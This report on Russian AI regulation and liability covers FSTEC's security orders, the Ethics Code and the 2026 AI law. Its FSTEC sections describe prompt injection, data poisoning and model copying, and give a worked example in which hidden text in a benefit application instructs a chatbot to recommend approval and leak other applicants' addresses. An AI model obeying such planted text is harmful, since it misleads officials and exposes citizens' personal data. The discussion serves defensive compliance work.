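# Alexey Lukatsky on Russian AI regulation and regulators' security requirements

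## Lukatsky, the Russian regulators, and the voluntary rules on AI

Alexey Lukatsky is a Russian information-security specialist who writes and lectures about computer security and its regulation. In his 2024 slide deck *Управление уязвимостями* ("Vulnerability management"), he introduced himself as a business consultant on security at Positive Technologies, with more than thirty years in the field, five books and over thirty training courses. He publishes on his blog, "Бизнес без опасности" ("Business without danger"), and on a Telegram channel, "Пост Лукацкого". Positive Technologies sells security products and is listed on the Moscow Exchange. It says more than 2,300 organisations use its technology and services. The company stands to gain when regulators demand more protection, which is relevant to Lukatsky's comments on regulation but doesn't show what he thinks of any particular rule.

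Lukatsky's views on the national AI strategy and the AI Ethics Code, both described below, are not established. A search found no dated statement from him on either document, but it did not reach his blog or Telegram channel, where such a statement would most likely appear.

### Who makes the rules

Russia has no single AI regulator. The president sets the direction by decree. The government issues its own decrees to fill in the details of federal laws, and the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the digital ministry) drafts many of these decrees.

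Security rules come mostly from two other bodies, FSTEC (the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which answers to the Defence Ministry) and the FSB (the domestic security service). Slides by the security firm CIBIT (2025) describe the usual division, in which FSTEC handles technical protection that does not involve cryptography and the FSB handles cryptography. For example, if a regional health department keeps patient records in a state information system, meaning a system run by or for a public body, FSTEC's requirements cover who can log in and how the department detects an intruder. If the department encrypts the records when sending them to a hospital, the FSB's rules cover the encryption tool. Adding an AI model to the system doesn't change this division, but it gives both agencies new risks to consider.

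The Bank of Russia sets binding information-security requirements for banks and other financial firms. On AI, it has so far also used non-binding recommendations, in an ethics code for the financial market published in July 2025.

The digital ministry has also been moving into AI security. In May 2025 Alexander Shoitov of the ministry described a "threat matrix" for AI, a table of the ways an attacker might attack a system. According to Shoitov (2025), in *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта*, the ministry was preparing one for state information systems and critical infrastructure, and was starting to test it with Tatarstan and the Novosibirsk and Sakhalin regions. A related matrix, by the company Gazinformservice, covers software development that uses machine-learning models and lists 61 threats and 141 available countermeasures. According to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon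 и Wildberries* (2026), by August 2026 the ministry planned to become the single centre for safe AI and had drafted a government decree with an estimated cost of 3 billion roubles. AI developers and owners of online services were among those who would pay.

### What happens to someone who ignores a rule

These bodies produce documents of very different force, and the word "regulation" tends to blur them.

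The state writes a strategy to instruct its own bodies. Ministries base their programmes and budgets on it, and state-owned companies adjust their plans. An official who ignores it may have to explain why to a superior. Private developers break no rule by not reading it, but they may lose grants and contracts to those who have.

A voluntary code binds only the companies that join it. A company that joins and then breaks its commitments risks embarrassment, and perhaps losing the goodwill of partners who took its signature seriously, but it does not face a fine.

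Unlike the voluntary rules, a regulator's order binds the organisations within its scope. FSTEC's Order No. 117, in force since 1 March 2026, applies to operators of state information systems, and an operator who disregards information-protection requirements can be fined under the Code of Administrative Offences. Such an order cannot go beyond the law that authorises it, so FSTEC cannot use it to decide who compensates a patient after a wrong diagnosis.

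A federal law can create duties for private companies, give a ministry new powers and change the rules that courts apply in a dispute. It can also set only a framework and leave the substance to later decrees. The AI bill that the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed in July 2026 is a framework law of this kind, according to *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026), a post on a Russian Linux site.

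### The national strategy

President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which runs to 2030, by Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019. Its stated aims are higher living standards, national security and public order, and a competitive economy with a leading position in AI. Most of the text covers how to achieve these aims through research, software, data, computing hardware, trained people, and a legal environment that lets companies use the results.

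The strategy's principles cover security in two senses that are easily confused. The first is protection from harm. The principles rule out using AI to harm people or organisations deliberately, and call for developers and users to prevent and reduce other bad consequences. The second is independence from foreign suppliers, which the strategy treats as part of technological sovereignty and which includes a preference for domestic AI. An organisation that has dealt with one of these problems may not have dealt with the other. A Russian model can have many vulnerabilities, and a foreign model can be well defended against intruders while its supplier is still able to switch it off.

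Putin revised the strategy by Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024. The revision added large generative models, which had barely featured in the 2019 version, and set numerical targets for many of the goals. For instance, supercomputer capacity for AI is to rise from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The share of citizens who trust AI is to rise from 55% to 80%.

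The more consequential addition for security specialists is a definition of "trusted" AI technologies. A trusted technology must meet security standards, and its developers must have taken objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics into account. Its use must also *exclude the possibility* of harming people, violating their basic rights, or damaging the interests of society and the state.

It is hard to see how anyone could show that last part. A tester can report how many of a thousand malicious inputs got through, but not that no harmful input exists, especially for a model that accepts any text. Taken literally, the definition would exclude nearly every useful system, including plenty of ordinary software. It works better as a statement of what the state would like, with the actual testing left to standards and regulators' orders. Gazinformservice's list of 61 threats is more modest than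 a guarantee of no harm, but an auditor could check it item by item.

On 26 November 2026, at the AI Journey conference in Moscow, Putin proposed updating Russia's AI strategy and approving a national action plan. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes him as referring to a strategy that runs to 2036. Since the 2019 decree ran to 2030, he presumably meant the new version, though the wording is ambiguous. Sovereignty was again prominent. Herzen (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ*, reports that Putin called for sovereign models and for protecting Russian infrastructure from outside dependence, and warned about employees using AI tools at work without their employer's knowledge. Security departments have spent years tracking down unapproved file-sharing services because they too let confidential data leave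 an organization without a record.

### The AI Ethics Code

The AI Ethics Code comes largely from industry. The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies, wrote it with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. The first signatories, including Sberbank, Yandex, MTS, VK and Gazprom Neft, joined in Moscow on 26 October 2021. The companies with the most AI to regulate therefore helped write the rules they signed, which is normal for a professional code but relevant to how one reads it.

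The *AI Ethics Code* covers only AI for civil use, and only ethical questions that legislation and technical regulation do not already settle. Each time parliament or a ministry sets a binding rule on some aspect of AI, the Code no longer covers that aspect.

Joining is voluntary, and members agree to follow the Code's recommendations. They are also expected to appoint someone responsible for AI ethics, and may set up an internal ethics commission. A national commission oversees the Code and there is a register of members, but none of this amounts to inspection. There is a mild incentive to join, because the Code allows membership to count in decisions about support measures and whom to deal with. If state customers began to require membership, joining would be much less voluntary for companies that depend on public contracts, even if the Code's text stayed the same.

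Under the rules, members should protect their AI systems from outside interference as far as they can, and have ways of telling users and developers when it occurs. They should also handle personal data lawfully, and the rules encourage voluntary certification. But the rules set no minimum security requirements. They include no list of attacks to test against and no deadline for reporting an incident. A member that hired a team to attack its own model for a month and one that only installed a filter could both claim in good faith to comply.

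The *AI Ethics Code* (2023) is firmer on responsibility. It has a chapter under the heading that responsibility "must be fully acknowledged when creating and using AI". A later clause bars members from handing responsibility for decisions to an AI system. A person or legal entity must always answer for the consequences, and members should work out in advance which participant is responsible for what.

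Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model from one company and runs it on another's servers, and the model misses a tumour. Under the Code, neither the hospital nor the developer can blame the algorithm. But the Code doesn't specify which of them pays, and only advises them to agree on that beforehand. If they haven't, the patient has to rely on ordinary law, and could hardly enforce the Code anyway, having never signed it.

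### The argument over voluntary rules

A common complaint about these documents is that they took the place of law. *Государственное управление и регуляторное пространство в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2022), an article in a Moscow law journal, states bluntly that Russia by then had a more or less full set of doctrines, strategic plans and standards, "if only formally", but no proper legal regulation of AI.

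That is nearly right as a description of 2022. Russia did have some binding law on AI, notably a 2020 statute that set up a five-year experiment in Moscow and loosened certain data rules for participants. But the statute was meant to let companies try things, and it set no general duties for people who build or run AI systems. Neither the strategy nor the Code could impose such duties, for the reasons already given.

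There is also a case for voluntary rules, which the government made before the Code existed. In its August 2020 policy concept on regulating AI and robotics, it favoured restrictive rules only where a use of AI carries an objectively high risk of harm, and called for more self-regulation, including ethics codes. The reasoning is that a legislator who writes detailed rules for a young technology will probably write the wrong ones, and companies will be stuck with them for years. A code is quick to write and easy to correct. It also gets a company's engineers and lawyers to discuss who is responsible for a model before anything goes wrong, whereas a statute on damages may prompt that discussion only afterwards.

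That seems a fair argument for starting with a code, but a much weaker one for having only a code, because the companies most likely to cause harm through carelessness are also the least likely to join one, or to take it seriously if they do. The Russian state no longer relies on voluntary rules alone. In 2026, Order No. 117 came into force, the Duma passed the AI bill, and the digital ministry estimated the cost of its decree. The Code's supporters can reasonably reply that they always intended this sequence, with voluntary rules while people learn and binding ones where the risk is high. Whether the binding rules apply where they should depends on their details, beginning with FSTEC's.

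## FSTEC's security requirements for AI in state information systems

FSTEC's binding rules on AI take up two of the more than seventy paragraphs in Order No. 117, a general order on information security. In April 2026 FSTEC followed it with a methodological document that lists the protective measures, and in August it proposed amendments with much more detail on AI. The same limited search also found no dated statement of Lukatsky's views on these documents or on the cost of complying with them.

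### What Order No. 117 replaced

Until 1 March 2026, operators worked under FSTEC's Order No. 17, issued in February 2013, which dealt mainly with state information systems in the narrow sense. Korotkova and Selifanov (2026) compare it with the new order in *Разработка подхода к автоматизации выбора мер защиты ГИС в переходный период* and show that the new order also covers the other systems that state bodies run, those of state unitary enterprises and state institutions, and municipal systems.

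Operators must also keep measuring their security once a system is running. They calculate a protection score every six months and, every two years, a maturity score that measures how well their security processes work. They send each score to FSTEC within five working days. They have between 24 hours and seven days to fix a vulnerability. Korotkova and Selifanov of Novosibirsk State Technical University say that some deadlines may mean bringing in staff outside working hours.

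The order's list of mandatory activities covers AI, along with matters such as contractors and denial-of-service attacks. An operator that adds a model to a state system must therefore fulfil all these general duties for it, as well as those in the two AI paragraphs.

### Paragraphs 60 and 61

Anton Basharin of Swordfish Security sums up paragraph 60 as the protection of data, models, parameters and processes. His slides, *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* (2026), present a method for testing AI systems against FSTEC's requirements. An intruder who alters the training data can teach a model to make a particular mistake. One who reaches the model file can copy or replace it. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and changing a few of them can alter its behaviour without leaving any noticeable sign. The processes include the software that feeds requests to the model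 and passes on its answers. This software is often the easiest part to attack because it has the same weaknesses as any other software.

Paragraph 61 requires statistical criteria for detecting unreliable answers, and a response when such answers occur. This is unusual in a security order, since a model can be wrong without an attacker. But it makes sense because a wrong answer that someone planted can look exactly like one the model made up, and an official who acts on either does the same damage.

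Vladimir Los of the Russian State University for the Humanities works through one possible criterion in his slides *О становлении отечественной системы сертификации технологий ИИ*. Suppose an operator puts M = 100 questions with known answers to a model, and it gets 90 right. The share of correct answers in the sample is p = 0.9, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/M)

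The margin comes to 0.059, so the true share probably lies between 84.1% and 95.9%.

The range is too wide to establish whether the model would be good enough if the operator had set a limit of 10% wrong answers. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 3,460 questions. Someone has to write a correct answer to each question and rewrite it when the rules change. Los lists this upkeep among the unsolved problems, along with automatically judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

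He also describes a method that counts visible defects in the output and needs no reference answers. In his example of 10,000 answers, 550 have one kind of defect, 500 have another, and 50 of these have both, so 1,000 answers (10%) have at least one defect. An operator could run this check every day, but it would miss a fluent answer that gives a citizen the wrong deadline for an appeal.

Los also points out that Order No. 117 allows operators to use "trusted" AI technologies when they monitor their own security, but that there is no register of such technologies. The national strategy defines the term, but no test could show that a technology meets the definition. An operator that wants an AI tool for detecting intruders presumably has to decide for itself whether the tool qualifies, and an inspector may disagree.

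### The threat database and the April 2026 document

FSTEC keeps a public database of threats and vulnerabilities, which operators use to work out what they need to defend against. On 23 December 2025 it added AI risks for the first time, as www1.ru (2025) reported. The entries name the parts of an AI system that an attacker might exploit:

- machine-learning models and the data sets used to train them
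- retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers
- LoRA adapters, small add-on files that adjust a large model to a particular task

They also describe how an attacker can exploit flaws in the software frameworks that AI systems run on, change a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or an agent's configuration, or send so many requests that legitimate users exhaust their quota.

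The database is too big to work through by hand. Korotkova and Selifanov count 227 threats and 83,991 vulnerabilities in it as of May 2026, and propose software to pick out the relevant ones for each system.

Order No. 117 has no complete list of measures, so operators turn to FSTEC's methodological document of 12 April, *The Composition and Content of Measures and Measures to Protect Information* (2026). It describes 96 measures and 18 broader activities, and sets documentation requirements for 42 of the measures and 15 of the activities. Section 3.18 covers AI.

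Basharin's testing method draws on that section, the two paragraphs of the order, the threat database and foreign guides. It contains 117 requirements (the match with the order's number seems to be a coincidence), of which he treats about 25 as key. These include checks for poisoned training data, leaks of personal data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The method isn't an official FSTEC one, and it leaves much of the work on RAG and agents to the next version, although FSTEC has listed RAG in its database since December 2025.

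### The August 2026 draft

FSTEC published its proposed amendments on 24 August 2026. *ФСТЭК ужесточит требования к защите ИИ в госинформационных системах* (Mikolenko, 2026) says they would regulate AI security in detail for the first time. Consultation closed on 15 September, and the planned start date is 1 March 2027. *Дайджест ИБ-регулирования. Июль–сентябрь 2026* (Antipov, 2026), a digest on the blog of the security vendor SearchInform, still described the amendments as a draft on 6 October. It is unclear whether FSTEC has since adopted them.

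Some measures would apply wherever an operator uses AI models. The operator would have to put the models in a separate segment of its infrastructure, so that an intruder who takes over a model's server does not automatically reach the rest of the network. Anyone entering the segment would need strengthened multi-factor authentication, so a stolen password would not be enough. Users would have only the rights they need for their work, which limits the damage a dishonest employee or a hijacked account can do. The operator would also have to log and analyse what users do when they access the segment, because it might otherwise never learn of an attack.

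Further measures would apply where a model processes restricted information, such as personal data, or carries out significant functions of the operator:

- **Access control for the models.** This stops people who have a legitimate reason to be in the segment from using or changing models that are not their business.
- **Filtering of inputs and outputs.** An input filter looks for prompt injection and other malicious requests. An output filter looks for information that should not leave the system, such as someone else's passport number.
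- **Request quotas.** A cap on each user's requests makes it harder to overload the model. It also slows down an attacker who sends thousands of questions in order to copy the model or extract what it learned from confidential data.
- **Limits on functions.** A model that can summarise one document but cannot search the whole archive is much less useful to an intruder.

Antipov expects the access restrictions and input limits to let organisations avoid prompt-injection attacks. That is probably too optimistic, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and an attacker can reword a malicious instruction as often as necessary. A filter will catch some attempts, but narrow rights and functions matter more because they limit the damage when the filter misses one.

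The draft would also require operators to prevent AI agents, including autonomous ones, from affecting the system's resources without authorisation, and to manage the agents' access rights under internal standards. An agent with broad rights can delete records because an attacker told it to, or because it misunderstood an ordinary request. Much would depend on what operators put in those standards. They might require an official to approve any irreversible action, but a careless operator might write standards that give the agent all of a clerk's rights.

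Similarly, where a contractor provides the AI model, the operator would set the protective measures in its own internal standards and regulations. The main danger is that confidential data leaves the operator's control. This is also a legal risk. Antipov reports that a Moscow court has, for the first time, treated the transfer of data to an AI service as a leak.

FSTEC drafted the amendments using the results of monitoring how the order works in practice, though by August the order had been in force for less than six months. The agency also told *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that it had added more than 23,000 vulnerabilities to its database since the start of 2025, over 2,000 of them critical and open to remote attack. Samusenko (2026) reports in *Какие уязвимости возникают из-за внедрения ИИ и как сегодня выстраивается киберзащита инфраструктуры* that some of the vulnerabilities are connected with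 AI. That is a reason to pay attention to AI, but without a figure, its share of the vulnerabilities is unclear.

### Example: a chatbot that reads citizens' applications

Suppose a regional ministry adds a chatbot to the state information system it uses to receive housing benefit applications. The chatbot reads each application, looks up the benefit rules and drafts a reply, which an official checks and sends. The applications contain names, addresses and incomes.

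Under the rules in force, the ministry must already do a fair amount:

- Cover the chatbot in its information-protection policy, internal standards and internal regulations, which operators have to approve, as ibtrans.ru's *Application of new requirements for information protection in state information systems* (2026) sets out.
- Check the AI entries in the threat database and decide which threats apply. For this chatbot they include tampering with the benefit rules it looks up.
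- Protect the chatbot's data, model, parameters and processes (paragraph 60).
- Choose a statistical criterion for unreliable drafts, and decide what happens when the chatbot fails it (paragraph 61). For instance, officials might write replies by hand until someone has found the fault.
- Fix vulnerabilities on time, and count the chatbot in the six-monthly protection score.
- Report security incidents, by default within 24 hours. This deadline comes from an FSB order of August 2026, which Antipov also describes.

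The August 2026 draft would add more specific tasks:

- Move the model into its own segment, require strengthened multi-factor authentication to enter it, give each official minimal rights and log what they do there.
- Control access to the model, filter the applications going in and the drafts coming out, set request quotas and restrict the chatbot's functions. These duties would apply because the applications contain personal data.
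- Manage the chatbot's own access rights, if the ministry later lets it act as an agent, for example by entering decisions in the benefits register.
- Write protective measures for the service into the ministry's own standards, if a contractor provides the model.

Suppose an applicant attaches a document with white text on a white background that instructs the chatbot to recommend approval and to add the addresses of the last ten applicants to its reply. The input filter might catch this. If it doesn't, a chatbot that can open only the current application has no other addresses to reveal, and if it does have them, the output filter might still block them. The recommendation is harder to deal with because a draft that recommends approval looks normal. The ministry then relies on the official to read the application, and on the logs if the official doesn't.

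A competent security team might take most of these steps under paragraph 60 anyway, but the draft would make compliance easier to check. An inspector can fairly easily see whether the model has its own segment and whether the filters are on, but would find it hard to judge whether a ministry has "protected the model".

If citizens chat with the bot directly, the ministry would have to decide whether they are entering the protected segment and need strengthened authentication. The simplest solution would probably be to keep them on the ministry's website and have a separate program pass their messages to the model.

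### What compliance costs

In its explanatory note to the draft, FSTEC says it expects no additional spending from the federal budget because the amendments build on existing legal provisions and concern parts of the security system that operators have already created.

Sergei Shcherbakov, technical director of the software vendor Stakhanovets, partly agrees. He told Mikolenko that the draft applies familiar mechanisms to AI and would not be a radical change for most security developers. But he expects extra work where models handle unstructured data and live traffic. Products would have to record users' questions and the model's answers, as well as the fact that someone used it, and this takes computing power. He roughly estimates that prices could rise by a few per cent to 15–20%, depending on how deeply developers integrate the controls.

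These two positions are compatible, because the note concerns the federal budget and the ministry in the example spends a region's money. A federal agency might also pay the higher price out of its existing budget by buying less of something else. Shcherbakov's figure is one vendor's guess about product prices, though his explanation for it is plausible. The operator also has to pay to protect the recorded conversations, since they contain citizens' personal data.

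Meeting the requirements may cost some buyers little extra. Vadim Kartashev, head of information security at the company behind the GigaChat Business model service, says its product already manages access rights and logs actions. He has an interest in selling it, but an operator who buys a finished corporate service will probably have less to add than one who built a chatbot from a free model.

The compliance burden also includes staff time, which neither the note nor Shcherbakov's estimate covers. Korotkova and Selifanov describe a shortage of qualified people and a growing number of reports. Choosing products is also a lot of work, because FSTEC's register alone lists 1,919 certified security tools, and some types of tool have no functional requirements to compare them by. Basharin thinks automation can handle 70–80% of the checks in his testing method. The rest need experts. A small municipal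 institution may not have any, and finding them could well be a bigger problem for it than a 15% price rise.

### Personal data and banks

Order No. 117 does not apply to a private clinic that installs the same chatbot, but a second FSTEC draft would. The agency prepared this draft in July 2026, according to the CNews article *В России введут требования к защите персональных данных при использовании ИИ* (2026). It sets new requirements for protecting personal data in information systems, including when organisations use AI. The requirements would replace Order No. 21, which is more than thirteen years old, and apply to businesses in every sector.

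This draft is less specific about AI than the August one. It lists AI, along with email and web services, among many technologies through which personal data may pass. Organisations would have to analyse their own threats and choose measures from the April 2026 document. They would also have to assess the maturity of their security before they start processing personal data, then every three years and after any incident. Contractors would have to provide the level of protection their customer sets. Antipov expects security workloads to multiply and contractors to charge more. SearchInform sells security products and has an interest in that forecast, but more assessments would mean more work. These requirements were also still a draft on 6 October 2026.

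The Bank of Russia has chosen a softer approach for the financial sector. On 16 June 2026 it published *AI security in finance*, which announced its first document to set out the risks of AI systematically, with possible attack tactics and protective measures. The document focuses particularly on critical processes such as payments. The published recommendations are for banks, other financial organisations and participants in the national payment system, among others. Like the Bank's ethics code, they are not binding. A bank can therefore choose not to separate its models from the rest of its network unless another rule requires it, but a regional ministry would have to separate them once the August draft took effect.

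## The proposed AI law and the question of who is liable

FSTEC can order a ministry to separate its AI models from the rest of its network, but only a federal law can change who is liable when a model harms someone. On 18 March 2026, the digital ministry proposed an AI law that included rules on liability. President Putin signed the law in July without any such rules, so the ordinary rules of Russian law still determine who is liable.

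The same limited search found no dated statement from Lukatsky on the bill, on whether Russia needs an AI law, or on who should be liable.

### The March 2026 bill

Ilya Pashchenko (2026), in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте*, calls the AI bill the first draft law on AI that a federal executive body officially published. The bill covered people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI in Russia, with a general exception for defence and state security. The planned start date was 1 September 2027.

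BGP Litigation (2026), in *Закон об ИИ в России*, a law firm's note for clients, sets out the duties. The bill divided them among four roles, apart from the state's own:

- Developers of models had to remove features that could lead to discrimination, document how the model works and where its limits are, and simulate the risks of its intended use.
- Operators of AI systems had to test whether someone could use the system unlawfully, record incidents and appoint people responsible for safety. If the system threatened life, health, property, the environment or state security, they had to suspend it at once.
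- Owners of AI services had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, limit illegal output and label synthetic audio and video.
- Users had to follow the service's rules and not bypass its safeguards.

One organisation could have several roles. The law firm KKMP explains that a company using a supplier's model through an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) would count as an operator, as would a company that added its own prompts, filters or document search. Either company would also be a service owner if it opened the service to outside users. A dental clinic with a booking chatbot would probably have been both, and would have had to test a model it could not inspect.

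In BGP Litigation's view, the ban on bypassing safeguards would probably have covered prompt injection and the poisoning of training data, but the bill did not define where permitted use ends. This omission matters to security testers because a tester hired by the owner does much the same things as an attacker.

Under the bill, state information systems, and important critical-infrastructure facilities belonging to state bodies and state corporations, could use only "trusted" models from a register. To be listed, a model had to meet security requirements set by FSTEC and the FSB, process data only in Russia, and meet quality requirements for its sector. The bill would have created the register that Los found missing and replaced the national strategy's impossible standard for trusted AI with testable requirements.

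The bill would have given citizens the right to an explanation and human review of autonomous decisions that affected them. In cases chosen by the government, companies would also have had to offer a service without AI. BGP Litigation expected this requirement to be expensive, since most companies that have adopted AI have already cut spending on human service. But the firm found the bill weaker on automated decisions than the existing personal data law. That law generally forbids decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing of personal data unless the person consents in writing, while the bill required only notice and a right to appeal.

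Pashchenko, who teaches law at Kuban State University, objected that the bill left its most important parts to later regulations, including the criteria for judging risk, the security requirements and the procedure for checking compliance. BGP Litigation liked the bill's risk-based approach much more but made a similar point about the missing details, without which companies could not tell from the bill what a compliant system looked like.

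### What parliament passed

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation criticised the bill. Experts said parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government also took up proposals from business, as Samusenko (2026) reports in *Правкомиссия одобрила законопроект о поддержке искусственного интеллекта*. By 22 June it had cut the text to 13 articles and shifted the emphasis from controlling AI to supporting Russian models.

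The government submitted the new version, titled "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies", to the State Duma later that week. The Duma gave it a first reading on 7 July and passed it in second and third readings the next day. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and the signed law appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July, as reported in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

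The law came into force on 1 September 2026, a year earlier than the March bill would have. But the provisions most relevant here, including the developers' security duties, start only on 1 March 2027. Systems already in operation have a transition period until September 2032.

The proposed law is also much narrower in scope. It covers only large foundation models, which have at least 1 billion parameters, perform many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Denuo notes that it does not cover computer vision or specialised models. A model that looks for tumours in scans would normally be both, so the law would not cover it, even though few uses of AI can harm a person more directly.

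The law replaces the register of trusted models with two categories of Russian model, "sovereign" and "national". For both, the developer must be under Russian control, and the data centres must be in Russia and belong to Russian companies. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the model must also pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must carry out the whole development and be able to reproduce it. A national model may include open-source components, which Denuo says could be Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

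The government may now decide where organisations can use only these models, for instance in state information systems. The March register would have depended on whether a model met FSTEC's and the FSB's security requirements, while the new categories depend mainly on who controls the model and where its data stay. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. The law does not list the security measures, so much depends on what the government adds.

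More changes may follow. Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said the Duma would have to return to the law's main provisions by the end of the year, according to the Duma's announcement, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). It is unclear whether it had done so by early December.

### Compensating the injured person

Without a special rule for AI, the Civil Code determines who compensates an injured person. Generally, whoever causes harm must compensate for it in full unless they prove they were not at fault. An employer is liable for harm its employees cause at work, and the treasury pays for harm caused by unlawful acts of state bodies. In some cases liability does not depend on fault, including harm from especially dangerous activities, such as driving, and from defects in goods and services that people buy for personal use.

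A patient whose private clinic missed a tumour would therefore normally claim against the clinic, which sold the service, and would not need to find out who trained the model. The clinic could not escape liability by blaming the model. The defence lawyer Alexei Zatsepin told Life.ru (2026), in *Машина врёт — человек платит*, that "the AI wrote it" is not a legal excuse. A deputy justice minister, Fedorov, said in June that AI also cannot be the subject of a crime because it has no consciousness or will, as RIA Novosti (2026) reported in *ИИ не может быть субъектом преступления*. The AI Ethics Code likewise bars its members from handing responsibility to an AI system.

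This means the machine can't be held liable, but it leaves open whether the doctor, the clinic or the developer is. The patient also has to show that the error caused the harm, which is difficult if the tumour was hard to see and a doctor working alone might have missed it too.

The March bill would have made each participant in the supply chain liable for the stage at which it could influence the result. Developers, operators and service owners would be liable for harm from defects that they could have found with reasonable care, unless they had taken steps to prevent the harmful result. Users would be liable for using an unlawful result if they had obtained it deliberately or by breaking the terms of use. Operators and users would not be liable for unlawful acts by others that they could not have prevented, or for hidden defects.

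That could have left the patient with nobody to claim from, even if it sounds fair to each company. The clinic would be exempt if the defect was hidden, and so would the developer if it could not reasonably have found the defect. Many failures of large models are like this, since nobody knows about them until a particular input triggers them. Under the existing consumer rule, the patient can claim for a defective service without showing that anyone was careless. The bill also promised compensation under civil law, so a court might have had to choose between the two regimes.

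The government avoided this problem by dropping the liability rules before it submitted the bill to the Duma. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that the government left responsibility for the results of AI to later regulations. Their scope is limited because a government decree cannot override the Civil Code. A decree might require developers to keep certain records, which would help a court work out what went wrong, but it could not take away the patient's claim against the clinic.

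### Fines and the Moscow leak ruling

A fine goes to the state, and the injured person gets none of it. An organisation can also be fined when nobody has been harmed, because the offence is breaking the rule. For example, a ministry that ignores FSTEC's requirements has violated them even if no intruder ever gets into its systems. Conversely, a clinic can meet every security requirement and still owe a patient compensation for a wrong diagnosis.

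The March bill set no fines of its own and referred to existing legislation. It would have let federal agencies start unscheduled inspections of AI operators to find breaches, and issue binding orders. The law that passed gives developers new security duties, but neither Denuo nor Pepeliaev Group describes a specific penalty for neglecting them.

A Moscow case from 2026 suggests that existing rules can apply to some uses of AI. Antipov describes it as the first in which a Moscow court recognised the transfer of data to an AI service as a leak. It is not established which court heard the case, what data were involved, whom the court held responsible or what penalty, if any, it imposed. It is therefore unclear whether the case concerned a company's data policy or one employee's mistake.

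Under the reported principle, sending data to an AI service is enough to cause a leak, even with no hacker or dishonest employee involved. A manager who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot to tidy up the formatting may therefore cause one in a few seconds, even if nobody else ever reads the list. The employer would then have a strong reason to block such services or provide an approved one. Other courts might see it differently, since a single ruling does not bind them as a precedent would in England or the United States. The customers would still need to bring their own claim to get any money.

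### When a contractor's model fails

Organisations often buy or rent the models they use, so an organisation may have to compensate an injured person for its supplier's mistake. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier. Under current law, this depends largely on their contract, including any cap on the supplier's liability. A clinic that pays a patient 5 million roubles may have to bear most of the loss if its contract caps the supplier's liability at 500,000, even if the model alone caused the harm.

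Liability for personal data follows a similar pattern. An organisation that has a contractor process the data generally remains liable to the people concerned, and the contractor is liable to the organisation. The August 2026 draft would have operators of state systems set the protective measures for contractors' models, which could make it harder for a ministry that set weak measures to blame its supplier afterwards.

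The March bill would have given an operator that had paid compensation an express right to recover the money from the developer. But the operator would have had to prove that the AI had defects and that the developer was at fault for them. BGP Litigation notes that there is no Russian court practice in such disputes, and expects that someone will have to develop a method for finding when things went wrong. The bill's requirements for documentation and incident records would have helped with that. The new law requires technical documentation only from developers of sovereign and national models, so a clinic that uses another model has to ask for it in the contract.

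Compensation is even harder to recover when the model is free and open-source, because the licence usually disclaims liability and the developer may be abroad. Under the new law, a Russian company that develops such a model further can itself count as a developer. If the result qualifies as a national model, the company at least has security duties, but the law doesn't make it pay for the harm.

### Should the law divide liability?

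In late September 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office also called for dividing responsibility more clearly between the developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the person who uses the result, according to *Парламентская газета* (2026), in *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ*. The government had removed a similar division three months earlier. Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, already sets out when the developer, the operator or an outsider who interfered with the system is liable to the user, as the lawyer Ilya Vasilchuk explained to Izvestia (2026), in *Юрист рассказал об ответственности за причиненный ИИ вред*.

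The argument for such a rule is mainly predictability. A small clinic cannot negotiate on equal terms with a large AI company and will probably sign whatever liability cap it is offered. A statute could set a minimum level of liability that the contract cannot remove. It would also help insurers, who need to know which company carries a risk before they can price it. Participants in a legal conference in Kazan went further and proposed compulsory insurance for owners of AI systems, as Garant reports in *Эксперты предлагают ввести обязательное страхование для владельцев систем ИИ*. With such insurance, the patient would be paid even if the clinic had no money.

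One argument against regulating AI now is that the technology is too young. Nezavisimaya gazeta (2024) warned that regulating something so "amorphous" could make Russia fall behind. It quoted Sergei Markov, a developer of the GigaChat service, who thought attempts to restrict AI could be riskier than a dangerous superintelligence. But Markov meant restrictions on development, and a rule on who pays for harm does not stop anyone from building a model. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, made a more moderate case for going step by step. He called the bill a starting point for regulation and said its main task was to define AI in law and give priority to Russian technology, as Kapranov and Samusenko (2026) report in *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке нейросетей*.

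A stronger objection is that the Civil Code already gives the injured person someone to claim from, and that a special regime may make things worse, as the exemptions in the March bill could have done. It seems better to leave the injured person's right to claim unchanged and legislate on relations between companies, which the law now leaves mostly to contracts. Duties to keep logs and disclose documentation would be a good start, because any division of liability is hard to apply without evidence.

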